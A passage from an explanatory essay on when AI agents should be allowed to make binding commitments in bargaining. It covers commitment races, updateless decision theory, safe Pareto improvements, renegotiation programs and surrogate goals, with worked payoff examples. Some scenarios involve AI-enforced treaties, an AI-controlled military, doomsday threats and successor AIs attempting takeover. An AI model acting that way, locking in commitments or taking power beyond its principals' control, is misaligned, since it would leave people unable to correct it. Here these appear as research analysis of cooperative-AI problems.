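An insurance deal is useful only if the winner keeps to it. Forethought recognises that a power confident of taking nearly everything would have a strong reason to break its word, and that sanctions or a bad reputation might not deter it. The two sides could grow in step and retaliate against small breaches before either can win outright. They could also delegate retaliation to AI systems that would carry it out even when doing so no longer made sense, or jointly build an AI-controlled military to enforce the deal. Most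 of this depends on each side being able to check what the other's systems will do. Forethought is unsure whether this would work but is "more hopeful than not".

*Freeing Thucydides*, a forum post that describes itself as speculative, is more optimistic. It argues that the parties can live with imperfect checks because the deal only has to be better than the alternative, and that AIs could jointly train a successor to enforce the deal. One reader objected that as the stakes rise, the parties might find the uncertainty intolerable and fight before they reach a deal.

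Forethought's main reservation, which is close to the case for understanding first, is that people might sign deals they later recognise as mistakes, even judged by what they could have known at the time. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

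To reduce this risk, Forethought suggests requiring people to show that they understand a deal before signing it, and capping the share of their future resources that they can stake, perhaps at 10%. It also suggests cancelling deals that a later AI model judges were poorly conceived. It is confident that, with safeguards like these, allowing some early deals would be much better than allowing none. It most favors deals to share power between major powers, though it considers these the hardest to achieve.

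The first safeguard is a limited version of putting understanding first. The power to cancel deals could weaken the insurance, since whoever comes out ahead will have a strong incentive to argue that the deal was a mistake. Forethought is also writing about deals between people or states, with AI mainly as the judge or enforcer. Its argument supports having reliable commitment devices early, but an AI agent that enforces a treaty between its makers has much less discretion than one that decides what to sign.

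### Rivals who have already committed

An agent whose developer withholds the ability to make commitments is still exposed to other agents' commitments. Suppose two agents have 100 to divide, and one binds itself to demand 90. If the other cannot commit, its best option is to accept the remaining 10. If it had visibly bound itself beforehand to refuse anything below 40, its rival would have done best to ask for 60, leaving it with 40 instead of 10.

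Every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, the result is the race that *The Commitment Races problem* describes. So this argument is strongest for a developer who cannot persuade the others to hold back, and much weaker as advice to the whole industry.

Early commitments don't have to be greedy, though. Suppose Alice and Bob, who share the computing cluster, each refuse only what would be unfair under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Alice insists on at least 60 hours and Bob on at least 28.6. These demands total 88.6 of the 100 hours, so they are compatible, and the two can negotiate over the remaining 11.4. Each also has some protection against a rival who wants nearly everything, provided the rival learns of this minimum before committing.

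But Alice and Bob can choose these limits only if they know about both ideas of fairness. If Alice had heard only of Kalai–Smorodinsky and Bob only of Nash, they would insist on 71.4 and 40 hours and clash as before. So even a purely defensive commitment needs some bargaining wisdom. Other defences, possibly including surrogate goals, may have to be in place before agents can threaten one another at all.

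### Learning by making small commitments

An agent may also need to make some commitments to learn to judge them well. In Koremenos's model, states find out how the gains from an agreement are divided by living under it, so studying the problem longer before signing would not give them all the information they need. An AI agent that has only studied negotiation has never had to carry out terms that turned out badly. Experimenters have trained agents to coordinate through contracts in simple games, so such practice is at least possible.

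However, an agent that practices with small commitments can learn habits that fail when the stakes are higher. Suppose its bold demands win it 10 points nine times out of ten and lose it 20 points in a clash the other time. Because the losses are small, it gains an average of 7 points per attempt and learns to be bold. If it later makes the same kind of demand where a clash would lose it 1,000 points, it will lose an average of 91 points per attempt.

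Developers could include damaging clashes in simulated negotiations, where the losses aren't real. The agent would get practice without being able to bind itself in the real world, so people who want understanding to come before commitment could accept this too. Simulations are less useful for preparing an agent for counterparts that its developers did not anticipate. To prepare for them, it might need to make real commitments with low stakes and short terms.

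This plan relies on small commitments not leading to larger ones too soon. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that limited agreements between powerful AIs would lead to broader ones, perhaps very quickly, because parties that find an acceptable settlement would rather make it permanent than leave it open to challenge. If that is right, developers could have little time between an agent's first practice commitments and irreversible ones.

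## The view that capable agents will manage the order themselves

Some people think developers can leave the timing of commitments to the agents. When DiGiovanni called for technical work on preventing conflict between AIs in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), a reader asked why the AIs couldn't do it, since they should be good at decision theory and bargaining. On this view, any agent able to do great harm will also see how to avoid foolish commitments. It will wait until it knows enough, or find that it can bargain well without binding itself early.

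DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, but he disputes the reasons people give for being confident that they will.

### Acting as if one had committed earlier

One reason is that an updateless agent may not need to commit in advance. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying gains you nothing, but before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. An updateless agent pays even if it never promised to, because it acts on the policy that looked best before the coin landed.

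Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, apply this to a game of Chicken in which Alice's opponent moves first but can predict her perfectly. Alice gets 0 if she drives straight and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent drives straight, and −10 if they crash. If she decides only after seeing the opponent drive straight, she will swerve. The opponent knows this and drives straight. If she is updateless and would drive straight regardless, the opponent predicts that and swerves, so she gets the benefit of throwing away her steering wheel without having to do so.

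Agents have much less reason to race to commit first if they can keep learning and later do what a wiser version of their past selves would have wanted to commit to. To do this, an agent would have to ignore any information that would weaken its bargaining position.

However, the past self may have overlooked that some opponents could be "crazy" and drive straight whatever Alice does. If she always drives straight, she loses 10 against each of them. If she swerves whenever the opponent doesn't, she loses 1 every time, because ordinary opponents will take advantage of her by driving straight too. So swerving is better if she thinks more than 10% of opponents are crazy.

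Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy opponents. Macé and colleagues call an updateless agent closed-minded if it sticks to its plan when a new possibility occurs to it. A closed-minded Alice crashes into the first crazy opponent she meets. An open-minded Alice realises that the approaching driver may be crazy and asks what probability she should have given this at the start. If her answer is 50%, she would lose 5 on average by driving straight, so she swerves.

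Open-mindedness would help avoid some of the mistakes that worry people who want agents to learn to bargain wisely before they can make binding commitments. DiGiovanni agrees that it would prevent clashes that happen only because an agent has never considered the others' idea of fairness.

But an ordinary opponent can exploit Alice's open mind by driving straight in order to make her think of crazy opponents. Macé and colleagues also describe an agent that refuses to change its policy when doing so would let others exploit it this way, but that agent crashes into opponents who really are crazy. They show that no version can always avoid both problems, and they prefer the one that others can sometimes exploit.

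The paper leaves open when an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded. An agent might do so if rivals found a fixed policy easier to predict, which would bring back the pressure to lock in a policy. Worry that early AIs would hastily adopt a bad form of updatelessness partly motivated the paper, so it offers little support for leaving the matter to those AIs.

#### When both sides are updateless

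Alice does well because her opponent responds to her policy. DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents may each ignore the other's demand in order to protect their own bargaining position, which puts them back in ordinary Chicken, where both choose at the same time. If a crash is 100 times as bad as giving way, as in the earlier table of payoffs, driving straight makes sense only for a driver who is more than 99% sure that the other will swerve. If a crash were only three times as bad, being 67% sure would be enough. Two agents with different starting beliefs can both be that sure, in which case both drive straight and crash.

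DiGiovanni also doubts that agents could rely on being updateless when it mattered. Acting on the latest information works well in the vast majority of decisions, so an agent would have to overcome a strong habit at the critical moment and convince its rivals that it had.

Even an agent that managed this would depend on its starting beliefs, and those would stop being enough to guide its choices long before it knew enough to commit permanently. It always has more to learn, some of it useful and some of it likely to give rivals a way to influence the agent, and it often can't tell which in advance. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't solve the problem, because what the agent has learned will affect that decision.

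Defenders of updatelessness reply that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning, since it can respond to each new fact as its past self would have wanted. That seems right, but the past self still has to decide which facts should change the agent's behaviour, and agents with different starting beliefs will decide differently. Greater intelligence may not settle this either, because an agent that knows more game theory will probably face rivals who also know more and are harder to predict.

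### Making unfair demands unprofitable

Another proposal is for an agent to accept unfair demands only some of the time. In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin explains a version from a work of fiction by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It starts from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.

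The second player could reject every offer below half. This gives the proposer a reason to be fair, but both players get nothing whenever they disagree even slightly about what is fair. Samin's alternative is to accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer would have done better by being fair.

Suppose the players are dividing 100 and the responder considers 50 each fair. A proposer who demands 60 would break even if the responder accepted 83.3% of the time (50 divided by 60). If the responder accepts 82% of the time, the proposer earns 49.2 on average, slightly less than the 50 from a fair offer. The responder earns 32.8 on average, but would earn nothing by always refusing. The table lists acceptance rates a little below break-even for larger demands.

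| Demand | Break-even acceptance rate | Responder accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 83.3% | 82% | 49.2 | 32.8 |
| 70 | 71.4% | 70% | 49.0 | 21.0 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 61% | 48.8 | 12.2 |
| 90 | 55.6% | 54% | 48.6 | 5.4 |

The same policy works in Chicken. In Samin's example, a fair arrangement would give each player 2, but one player has committed to not swerving. That player gets 5 if the other swerves and −100 if they crash. If the other swerves 97% of the time, the committed player averages 1.85, less than the 2 it would have got by cooperating. They crash 3% of the time, whereas they would crash every time if the other player never swerved.

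If every agent behaved like this, the order of commitments would matter much less. The responder treats a binding demand like any other offer, so a rival gains nothing by committing first. Samin concludes that smart agents will rarely threaten each other or take part in commitment races.

But the policy requires a good deal of bargaining wisdom. The responder needs to have an idea of what is fair and to know how much the other side would gain from the demand. If an agent knows nothing about the other side's payoffs, Samin advises it not to give in, which brings back the risk of a clash.

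One reader also pointed out that anyone would swerve to avoid a boulder, so an aggressive agent has a reason to make itself look like one. Samin replied that an agent should swerve for natural boulders but not for those that someone put there to influence it. This policy works only if the agent can tell the two kinds apart.

Repeated offers cause trouble too. Suppose a proposer asks for 9 out of 10, the responder accepts about half the time, and the proposer offers an even split after each refusal. The proposer then averages 7 and the responder 3. Samin suggests rejecting the first offer from anyone who might improve it, then explaining the policy. But as another reader noted, people sometimes improve an offer because they have learned something new, and a responder can't always tell this from a trick.

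#### Rivals who don't expect the policy

DiGiovanni's main objection is that the policy prevents conflict only if nearly everyone adopts it or if others choose their policies in response to it. The agent refuses to let its rival's demand determine its own policy, to avoid being exploited. The rival may reason the same way, expect most agents to give in to a firm demand, and bind itself to a high one.

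Judging by the table, this seems to be a serious problem. Suppose a proposer thinks that some agents follow the policy and the rest accept anything. It then does better by asking for 90 than by asking for 50, unless it is about 97% sure that it will meet an agent with the policy. If those agents always refused a demand for 90, being 44% sure would be enough to deter it. Accepting unfair demands some of the time reduces the damage when a rival is stubborn, but it also weakens the policy as a deterrent to a rival that is unsure whom it will meet.

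This disagreement came up again in the comments on the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda. One commenter defended logical decision theories, in which an agent treats its choice as also settling the choices of others who reason the same way. Citing Samin's post, the commenter said that smart agents following such theories would solve the problem without needing to know the details of bargaining. DiGiovanni replied that a rival who knew about the policy would regret making a threat, but might have committed to the threat while expecting a different policy.

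The defender doesn't explain why a rival would expect the right policy before committing. DiGiovanni shows that a rival could be wrong, but not how often capable agents would be wrong by enough to cause a disaster. Samin's policy also keeps one advantage despite DiGiovanni's reply, since it avoids many clashes even when a rival has misjudged it.

### Whether capable agents will decide alike

Rivals would be easier to predict if all sufficiently capable agents reasoned the same way. An agent that chose a fair demand could then take its choice as strong evidence that others would do the same. DiGiovanni accepts that capable agents will probably converge on the most effective methods for many kinds of problem, but he doubts they will do so in bargaining.

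Two agents can share a decision theory and still make different decisions. They may model the situation differently, pay attention to different evidence, or take different shortcuts when an exact calculation is too hard. The best method also depends on who else is bargaining. An AI that has mostly dealt with timid counterparts may learn to make high demands, while an equally capable AI that has dealt with stubborn ones may learn to be careful.

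DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026) considers whether agents could instead learn to predict one another from experience. He thinks predictions based on their records could easily be wrong. A rival's past decisions reflect what it believed about others at the time, and it may have changed its mind since. Those decisions may also have involved lower stakes, or been made where someone could enforce the rules. He suggests that rational agents may fall into several clusters, and that they could use their similarity to predict each other accurately only within a cluster.

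DiGiovanni says that clashes are not inevitable. He also thinks aggressive demands are unlikely to be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. This makes it plausible that most capable agents would avoid disaster most of the time, but it doesn't guarantee that every pair of powerful agents will.

### Commitment races as a technical problem

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post, gives the most confident version of the view. ASI means artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The post is mainly about superintelligences in distant parts of the universe that deal with each other by simulation. It argues that they don't need to hurry, because an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it settles on its own commitment before it runs the simulation and learns the other side's commitment.

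Two agents could still choose incompatible demands, so the post suggests commitments that limit the loss when demands exceed the total by a small amount. Suppose each agent claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, then destroys a further 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each agent's penalty triggers another from the other agent, but the penalties shrink at each step, and both agents end up with 47%.

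The scheme depends on the agents guessing each other's demands quite well. By the same rule, if both claimed 60%, each would get only 20%, and if both claimed two-thirds, they would destroy the whole pie. The post assumes that superintelligent agents would guess well because they would understand each other's biases.

The author soon became less confident. On 13 April, they put the chance that the solution works at 75%, since an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it. Three days later, they reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent might add an exception to its commitment, giving way to any rival that bound itself before it could have known about the exception. This seems safe, because such a rival could not have committed in order to exploit the exception. But if enough agents include it, those that commit in ignorance will win, and the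 race may start again. The author still thinks the scheme might stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

The claim about time pressure also applies less well to AI agents on Earth. Two distant superintelligences can each put off looking at the other, but a company's negotiating agent may have to answer an offer today, and its rival may be about to make a binding demand.

### Bargaining before agents are very capable

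Agents may face high-stakes bargaining well before they are as capable as these arguments assume. DiGiovanni notes that an AI could gain a lot of power without being especially good at bargaining. Skill at solving problems alone, or at getting everyone to do their part in a shared plan, doesn't necessarily carry over to commitment races, which he considers surprisingly subtle. He thinks it would be complacent to assume that early AIs will handle them better than human specialists.

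An agent can manage the order itself only if its developers have left it free to wait, and they can also take the decision away before it is capable of making it. In reply to the reader who wanted to leave the problem to the AIs, DiGiovanni described an AI trained to make fair demands and punish unfair ones, with no other safeguards. The AI might later understand what was wrong with this policy but be unable to change it.

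DiGiovanni suggests, at a minimum, telling AIs to be cautious about difficult questions of decision theory when they may have to act without consulting a human. But the humans they do consult will also need to understand the problem.

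## The view that the kind of commitment matters more than its date

An agent that knows little about its rivals can commit to a few things it is unlikely to regret and decide on its demands later. People who take this view ask which commitments are safe for an agent that still has a lot to learn. Most of the research comes from a small group at or close to the Center on Long-Term Risk.

### What an agent can do before it bargains

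DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, published in June 2026, divides the dealings between two agents, Alice and Bob, at time T, the first moment when both know which single program the other has committed to. After T, the programs bargain by reporting what each agent demands and what that agent will do if talks fail. The agents then either divide the resource or lock in incompatible demands.

The agents make their important choices before T. At any moment, Alice can commit to constraints on her program and try to show them to Bob. She can open or close the channels through which she learns what he has committed to, such as a server they both trust. Or she can prepare by thinking more or developing better ways to commit.

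Closing a channel can protect an agent. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program that she can't yet make credible. In the meantime, Bob might bind himself to a high demand, which only makes sense if he expects it to influence her. If she visibly closes her channel, he has less reason to make that commitment. Closing her channel is also risky, because Bob may close his for the same reason.

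Opening a channel can also be harmful. DiGiovanni imagines that Alice has registered her program on a server and that the program can detect whether Bob looked at it before choosing his own. If he looked, he probably did so to adjust to her demands, so she does better by demanding more when he looks. Bob can foresee this and may prefer to commit without looking.

Alice can also commit now to how she will commit later. For example, she could hand her remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. A norm of impartiality in her model specification would be another such commitment. It might forbid her from insisting on terms she would reject if she and Bob swapped places, which would rule out some of the most aggressive programs.

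This norm doesn't rule out every clash, though. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both treat the parties symmetrically, so two agents with the norm could still fight over the computing cluster. A partial commitment can also do a lot of damage. A successor's decision theory may affect everything it does for years, and the successor may not be able to tell if the theory is bad.

DiGiovanni's model leaves out the choices of human developers. It also leaves out reputation, because only two agents meet at a time. The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information. He expects real agents to violate both assumptions, but doubts that this would change which ways of preventing conflict look most promising.

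### Changing what happens when bargaining fails

An agent could commit to making failure less harmful instead of limiting its demands. This is the idea behind safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagined people who send representatives to play a game for them, by default with instructions to play as well as possible. They asked whether the people could agree on different instructions that guarantee everyone at least as good a result, without having to estimate how the representatives will play.

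Suppose two countries would otherwise go to war over some territory. They could tell their representatives to accept a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both would have the same prospects as before, but nobody would have to fight. This requires them to know and agree on the odds. If they don't, AIs might be able to simulate the war and honour the result.

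An ordinary compromise is harder to reach because the parties may disagree about what would happen without it. If each side expects the other to back down, an even split looks like a loss to both. Nathaniel Sauerberg, a computer scientist, discussed this problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) seminar. Even parties that can make any joint commitment they like may not know how they would otherwise have played, and posturing may stop them from revealing what they believe. An SPI avoids this problem by keeping the strategic situation the same and improving the payoffs.

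#### How renegotiation works

AI agents can clash even when they can read each other's programs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Each prefers a different slot, but both would accept a third that they like less. An assistant could use a flexible program that asks for its favourite slot but gives way to a program that never budges. If each expects the other to be flexible, each does best by never budging, and the meeting doesn't happen.

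DiGiovanni and colleagues' answer is to add a renegotiation procedure to whatever program an agent would otherwise have used. Suppose agents A and B are choosing between two joint projects. One is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, and the other is worth 40 to A and 60 to B. If they can't agree, both get 0. Each agent's original program insists on 60. With renegotiation, A's program does the following:

1. It checks whether B's program also renegotiates. If not, it follows A's original program.
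2. If B's program does renegotiate, it works out what the two original programs would have done. Here, both would have insisted on 60 and got nothing.
3. It proposes something better for both, such as tossing a coin to choose the project, which is worth 50 to each on average.
4. If B's program proposes the same thing, they do it. Otherwise, they clash as before.

If B's original program would have given way, A would still get 60. Renegotiation only matters when the original programs would have wasted something.

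DiGiovanni argues that rivals could not exploit this approach by demanding more, as they could with a promise to back down if demands clash. A's program renegotiates only if B's program makes the same demands as it would have made against A's original program. If B demands more because A is willing to renegotiate, B loses the chance to renegotiate.

Renegotiation can make both agents better off without settling their dispute. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. A demands half the influence, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but each then tries to take over without using any doomsday devices. This outcome is terrible, but it is better for both than B setting off the device.

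#### What the theorem guarantees

In step 3, A and B may propose different improvements. For example, A might want a lottery that favours its own project 70% of the time, while B wants the reverse. The agents face their original bargaining problem again. Researchers call this the SPI selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by having each program name a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other's program. If the two sets overlap, a rule picks an outcome from the overlap. They prove that, under certain assumptions, agents lose nothing by making their sets large enough to guarantee both a minimum payoff. This minimum is the least an agent could get in any efficient outcome, one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

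In the example, either project is efficient, and so is any lottery between them, so the minimum is 40 each. A adds to its set every outcome that gives B exactly 40 and A at least 40. B does the same with the roles reversed. The only outcome they both add is 40 each, which they can reach by tossing a coin to choose a project and then cancelling it 20% of the time. This wastes some value, but each agent gets as much as it would have got by giving in completely.

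The fallback is safe for A to offer because B could get 40 anyway by accepting A's demand. If A offered B a fallback worth 45, B would have a reason to reject the demand and wait for the fallback.

The guarantee is much weaker when the parties can divide things however they like:

| Possible agreements | If demands clash | Guaranteed minimum | Gain compared with a clash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
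| One project or the other (60 and 40) | 0 each | 40 each | 40 each |
| Any division of 100 | 0 each | 0 each | None |
| Any division of 100 | −50 each | 0 each | 50 each |

If any division is possible, one efficient outcome gives everything to B, so A's minimum is 0. Two agents that each demand 60 of a freely divisible 100 could therefore still end up with nothing. The theorem helps if conflict is worse than surrender. The last row shows such a case, based on an example in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024). Two nations are dividing territory worth 100, and each would lose 50 in a war. Under the theorem, they would avoid war, but they might leave the territory unused.

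The theorem is about preventing catastrophes, and it doesn't make agents good at reaching deals. The researchers also show that they can't raise the minimum without stronger assumptions, because some agents will hold beliefs that give them no reason to accept anything better for the other side.

#### The assumptions

The theorem assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs and can read each other's programs, including how a program would have responded to a different counterpart. It also assumes that they choose their programs independently, so neither can influence the other by committing first. Each must believe that the other won't punish it for being more willing to renegotiate.

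Macé and colleagues originally called their assumptions about beliefs mild. Their July 2026 *Update for readers* calls them "arguably strong", after the researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out a problem with the proof's reasoning. The published version of the program offers its fallback to any counterpart that renegotiates, however aggressively, so a counterpart has little to lose by pushing harder. Offering the fallback only to counterparts that don't push harder might solve the problem, but the update describes this repair as promising rather than certain.

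Today's AI agents can't check each other's programs this thoroughly. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies SPIs that rely on commitments others can verify only after the fact, which may be easier to arrange. The paper gives efficient ways to tell whether an SPI exists in some cases and shows that the problem is computationally hard in others.

For a debate about timing, the most serious gap is the assumption that nobody moves first, because it removes the commitment race. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, but says this needs more checking. If SPIs are harder to arrange once one agent has moved, an agent that waits too long could lose the chance to arrange one.

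SPIs require less bargaining wisdom than ordinary deals. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair, which is where Alice and Bob went wrong over the computing cluster. But they still need to know enough about each other's values to recognise an improvement, and each has to judge how the other will respond to its offer.

### Surrogate goals

An agent can use a surrogate goal to change what others threaten. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term in a 2017 blog post.

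Suppose a company's AI agent looks after customer records worth 100 to the company. A blackmailer threatens to destroy them unless the agent pays 10. The agent pays 90% of the time, and when it refuses, the blackmailer carries out the threat, which costs the blackmailer 5. On average, the company loses 19 (90% of 10 plus 10% of 100) and the blackmailer gains 8.5.

Now suppose the company trains the agent to care as much about a worthless file as about the records, and the blackmailer could destroy the file at a cost of only 1. The agent is as likely to pay to save the file as to save the records. The blackmailer does better by threatening the file, because the threat brings in as much money and costs less to carry out. The blackmailer's average gain rises to 8.9, and the company's average loss falls to 9 because the company loses only the worthless file if the agent refuses.

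The company has not become better at resisting blackmail, so the blackmailer has no reason to object. But the blackmailer must believe that the agent will treat the two threats alike. If the blackmailer has some doubt, the agent can make threats to the file slightly more attractive, for example by being just as likely to pay when the threat would cost the blackmailer much less to carry out.

Surrogate goals could also be easier to verify than renegotiation programs. If a company gives its agent a surrogate goal and leaves the bargaining entirely to the agent, others may only need to check that the agent's goal has changed. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still investigating whether this would work. But the new goal might also affect what the agent does outside bargaining, whereas an agent can renegotiate without changing its goals.

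#### Why the goal may have to come first

A surrogate goal arguably works only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. Suppose the company first decides how tough its agent should be, knowing that any threats will soon target a worthless file. The company has little to lose from a clash, so it may make high demands. A rival who expects this has no reason to accept the surrogate goal, and may threaten the records instead.

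If the agent gets its surrogate goal before it sets its own demands, it really cares about the file. It has as much reason to avoid a clash as it would if the records were at risk, so a rival has less to fear from the arrangement.

This reverses the simple rule that understanding should come before commitment. If a company waited for its agent to become a wise bargainer, the agent or the company might already have made commitments that spoiled the surrogate goal. The agent doesn't need to know its future rivals' ideas of fairness to adopt a surrogate goal. But somebody, probably the developers in the case of early AI agents, has to understand surrogate goals well enough to choose a harmless target and make commitments in the right order.

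The case for going first depends partly on what rivals will require before they cooperate with an SPI, which the Center on Long-Term Risk treats as an open question.

### Whether protection makes agents bolder

Agents protected from conflict might take more risks, as people with good insurance sometimes do. In the two-project example, suppose A is sure that B would agree to toss a coin, which is worth 50 to A. A could instead insist on 60, and thinks B would give way 80% of the time. Without renegotiation, insisting is worth 48 on average (80% of 60), so A settles for the coin toss. If renegotiation guarantees A 40 after a clash, insisting is worth 56 on average (48 plus 20% of 40), so A insists.

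B now gets 40 whether or not it gives way, but it would have got 50 if renegotiation had never been possible. An SPI makes everyone at least as well off given the programs they started with, but here the prospect of an SPI changed which program A started with.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to cooperate with an SPI only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. It has two candidates for what this means:

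- Participation independence: A makes the same demands as it would if B had refused to take part in the SPI.
- Foreknowledge independence: A makes the same demands as it would if it had known, before setting them, that B would refuse.

A can satisfy participation independence by insisting on 60 whatever B does. B then gains nothing by refusing to renegotiate, since it would face the same demand without the protection. But A would have settled for the coin toss if it had known that B would refuse, so A violates foreknowledge independence.

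Participation independence is enough for the 2025 theorem. Foreknowledge independence is harder to achieve, because A's developers would have to stop their plans for an SPI from influencing any of their earlier decisions about how A bargains. In practice, it helps when A meets an agent that won't use SPIs, because A's demands are no higher than they would have been anyway, so the attempt to prevent conflict hasn't made conflict more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk is unsure whether rivals would insist on foreknowledge independence. If they do, the case for adopting surrogate goals first becomes stronger.

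Agents may also refuse SPIs to look tough. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page mentions signalling aggressiveness as one of the obstacles. An agent that gives up protection from conflict appears confident that others will give way, and some might. Refusing seems most likely to work if others judge the agent by a crude sign, such as whether it uses SPIs at all, instead of looking closely at its program.

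### Shutting the option out

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without special effort by humans. It worries that an AI or its developers will make SPIs unavailable by mistake, as with the rule against changing an AI's values without human approval.

An agent could also commit to a bad rule because of faulty reasoning. Suppose Bob decides not to let Alice's commitments influence him, because he doesn't want to reward her for moving first. He might then commit to ignoring all offers of an SPI, since accepting one would mean responding to something she did. DiGiovanni finds this reasoning unconvincing, because Bob's reason to ignore Alice's demands doesn't imply that he would do worse by learning that she is willing to avoid a war. But if Bob has already committed to the rule, he can't act on this distinction when he discovers it.

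Telling agents to avoid early commitments could cause the same problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that efforts to stop AIs from ruling out SPIs might make them put off commitments that would have supported SPIs. This is partly why it plans to test models for narrow, clear mistakes in reasoning instead of discouraging commitment in general. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes this work in more detail.

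### Contracts and expiry dates

SPIs are unfamiliar and depend on technology that may take time to develop. Developers could also allow simpler commitments early on, such as contracts that need everyone's consent or commitments that expire.

A contract is safer than a unilateral demand in that it can lock in a mistake only if both agents sign it. If A and B each propose a contract that gives the proposer 60 of 100, neither is bound, and they can try again.

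That protects an agent from clashes better than from bad deals. An agent that doesn't understand what it is giving up can sign away most of its future profits, and a better-informed counterpart may encourage it to. The signatories can also agree to something that harms a third party, such as fixing prices. Agents can also fail to find the best deal. In *Negotiated Binding Agreements*, Gavan (2025) models agents that propose actions in rounds until they all confirm the same agreement, and considers how the result can be inefficient even though they all consented to it.

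Expiry dates limit the damage from a mistake, but they don't necessarily make bold demands less tempting. Suppose two agents share 100 a month. A can have an uncontested 50, or bind itself to demand 60 and get nothing if B has made an incompatible commitment. A does better on average by demanding 60 if it is more than 83% sure that B will accept (50 divided by 60). That threshold is the same whether the commitment lasts for three months or ten years, because a shorter term reduces the possible gain and loss by the same proportion.

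An overconfident agent would therefore make the same mistake, but it would lose 150 over three months in a clash instead of 6,000 over ten years. It could then learn from the result and demand less next time. The agent would need less wisdom to survive a mistake, but just as much to make the right choice. A rival would also have more reason to wait out a short commitment.

A time limit doesn't help if carrying out the commitment does permanent damage. An agent might bind itself for only a day to attack anyone who refuses its demand, but the attack could destroy things that nobody can replace. For early commitments, developers would therefore need to limit what an agent can commit to, as well as how long the commitment lasts.

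## Does knowing more lead to better commitments? What bargaining theory shows

The case for understanding first assumes that agents make better commitments when they know more. Bargaining theory supports this for some kinds of knowledge, but learning can also make an agent bolder, and sometimes an agent does better by refusing to learn.

### A game of committing or waiting

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100. Each can commit to demanding 60 or wait and negotiate, and must choose without knowing what the other has done. If both wait, they split the 100 equally. If only one commits, the other accepts the remaining 40. If both commit, they get nothing. The table shows Alice's payoffs.

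| Alice's choice | Bob commits | Bob waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commit to 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Wait | 40 | 50 |

Let p be the probability that Bob commits. Alice averages 60(1 − p) if she commits and 40p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 10p if she waits. Committing is better for her when 60 − 60p > 50 − 10p, or p < 0.2.

If agents in a large population meet in pairs, and everyone knows that exactly one in five commits, nobody gains by switching because both choices are worth 48 on average. Two committed agents meet in 4% of encounters (0.2 × 0.2), so some conflict remains even though everyone's beliefs are accurate. A custom about who gets to commit, such as letting the seller name the price, would remove that conflict, but one side would always get 60 and the other 40.

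The results are very different when Alice and Bob misjudge each other:

| What they believe | What they do | Chance of conflict | What they get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both correctly think 20% of agents commit | One in five commits | 4% | 48 each on average |
| Both think the other has a 10% chance of committing | Both commit | 100% | 0 each |
| Both think the other has a 30% chance of committing | Both wait | 0% | 50 each |
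| Alice thinks 10%, Bob thinks 30% | Alice commits, Bob waits | 0% | 60 for Alice, 40 for Bob |

At 10%, committing looks worth 54 and waiting 49, so both agents commit, and conflict is certain. At 30%, committing looks worth 42 and waiting 47, so both wait. They overestimate the danger, but they do better than agents with accurate beliefs.

Better information helps agents who underestimate how often others commit, but it can hurt agents who overestimate it. Suppose Alice and Bob are both about to wait, and each studies the other closely enough to predict this. Each now expects to get 60 instead of 50 by committing, but if both commit, they get nothing. Underestimating how often others commit can also benefit an agent, as it does for Alice in the last row, so an agent that has mostly met cautious rivals may never find out that its estimates are too low.

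Making conflict worse discourages commitment, but agents may still commit. If each agent loses 100 in a clash, committing is worth 60 − 160p, where p is the probability that the other agent commits. Committing is then the better choice only if p is below 1/15, or about 6.7%. In a population with accurate beliefs, clashes would happen in about 0.4% of encounters. But two agents who each thought the other had a 5% chance of committing would both commit, and each would lose 100.

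### Before and after the facts are known

After a costly conflict, both sides can always point to a settlement they would have preferred. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that even very smart agents may miss such a settlement, because the best choice given what an agent knows beforehand may not be the best choice in hindsight.

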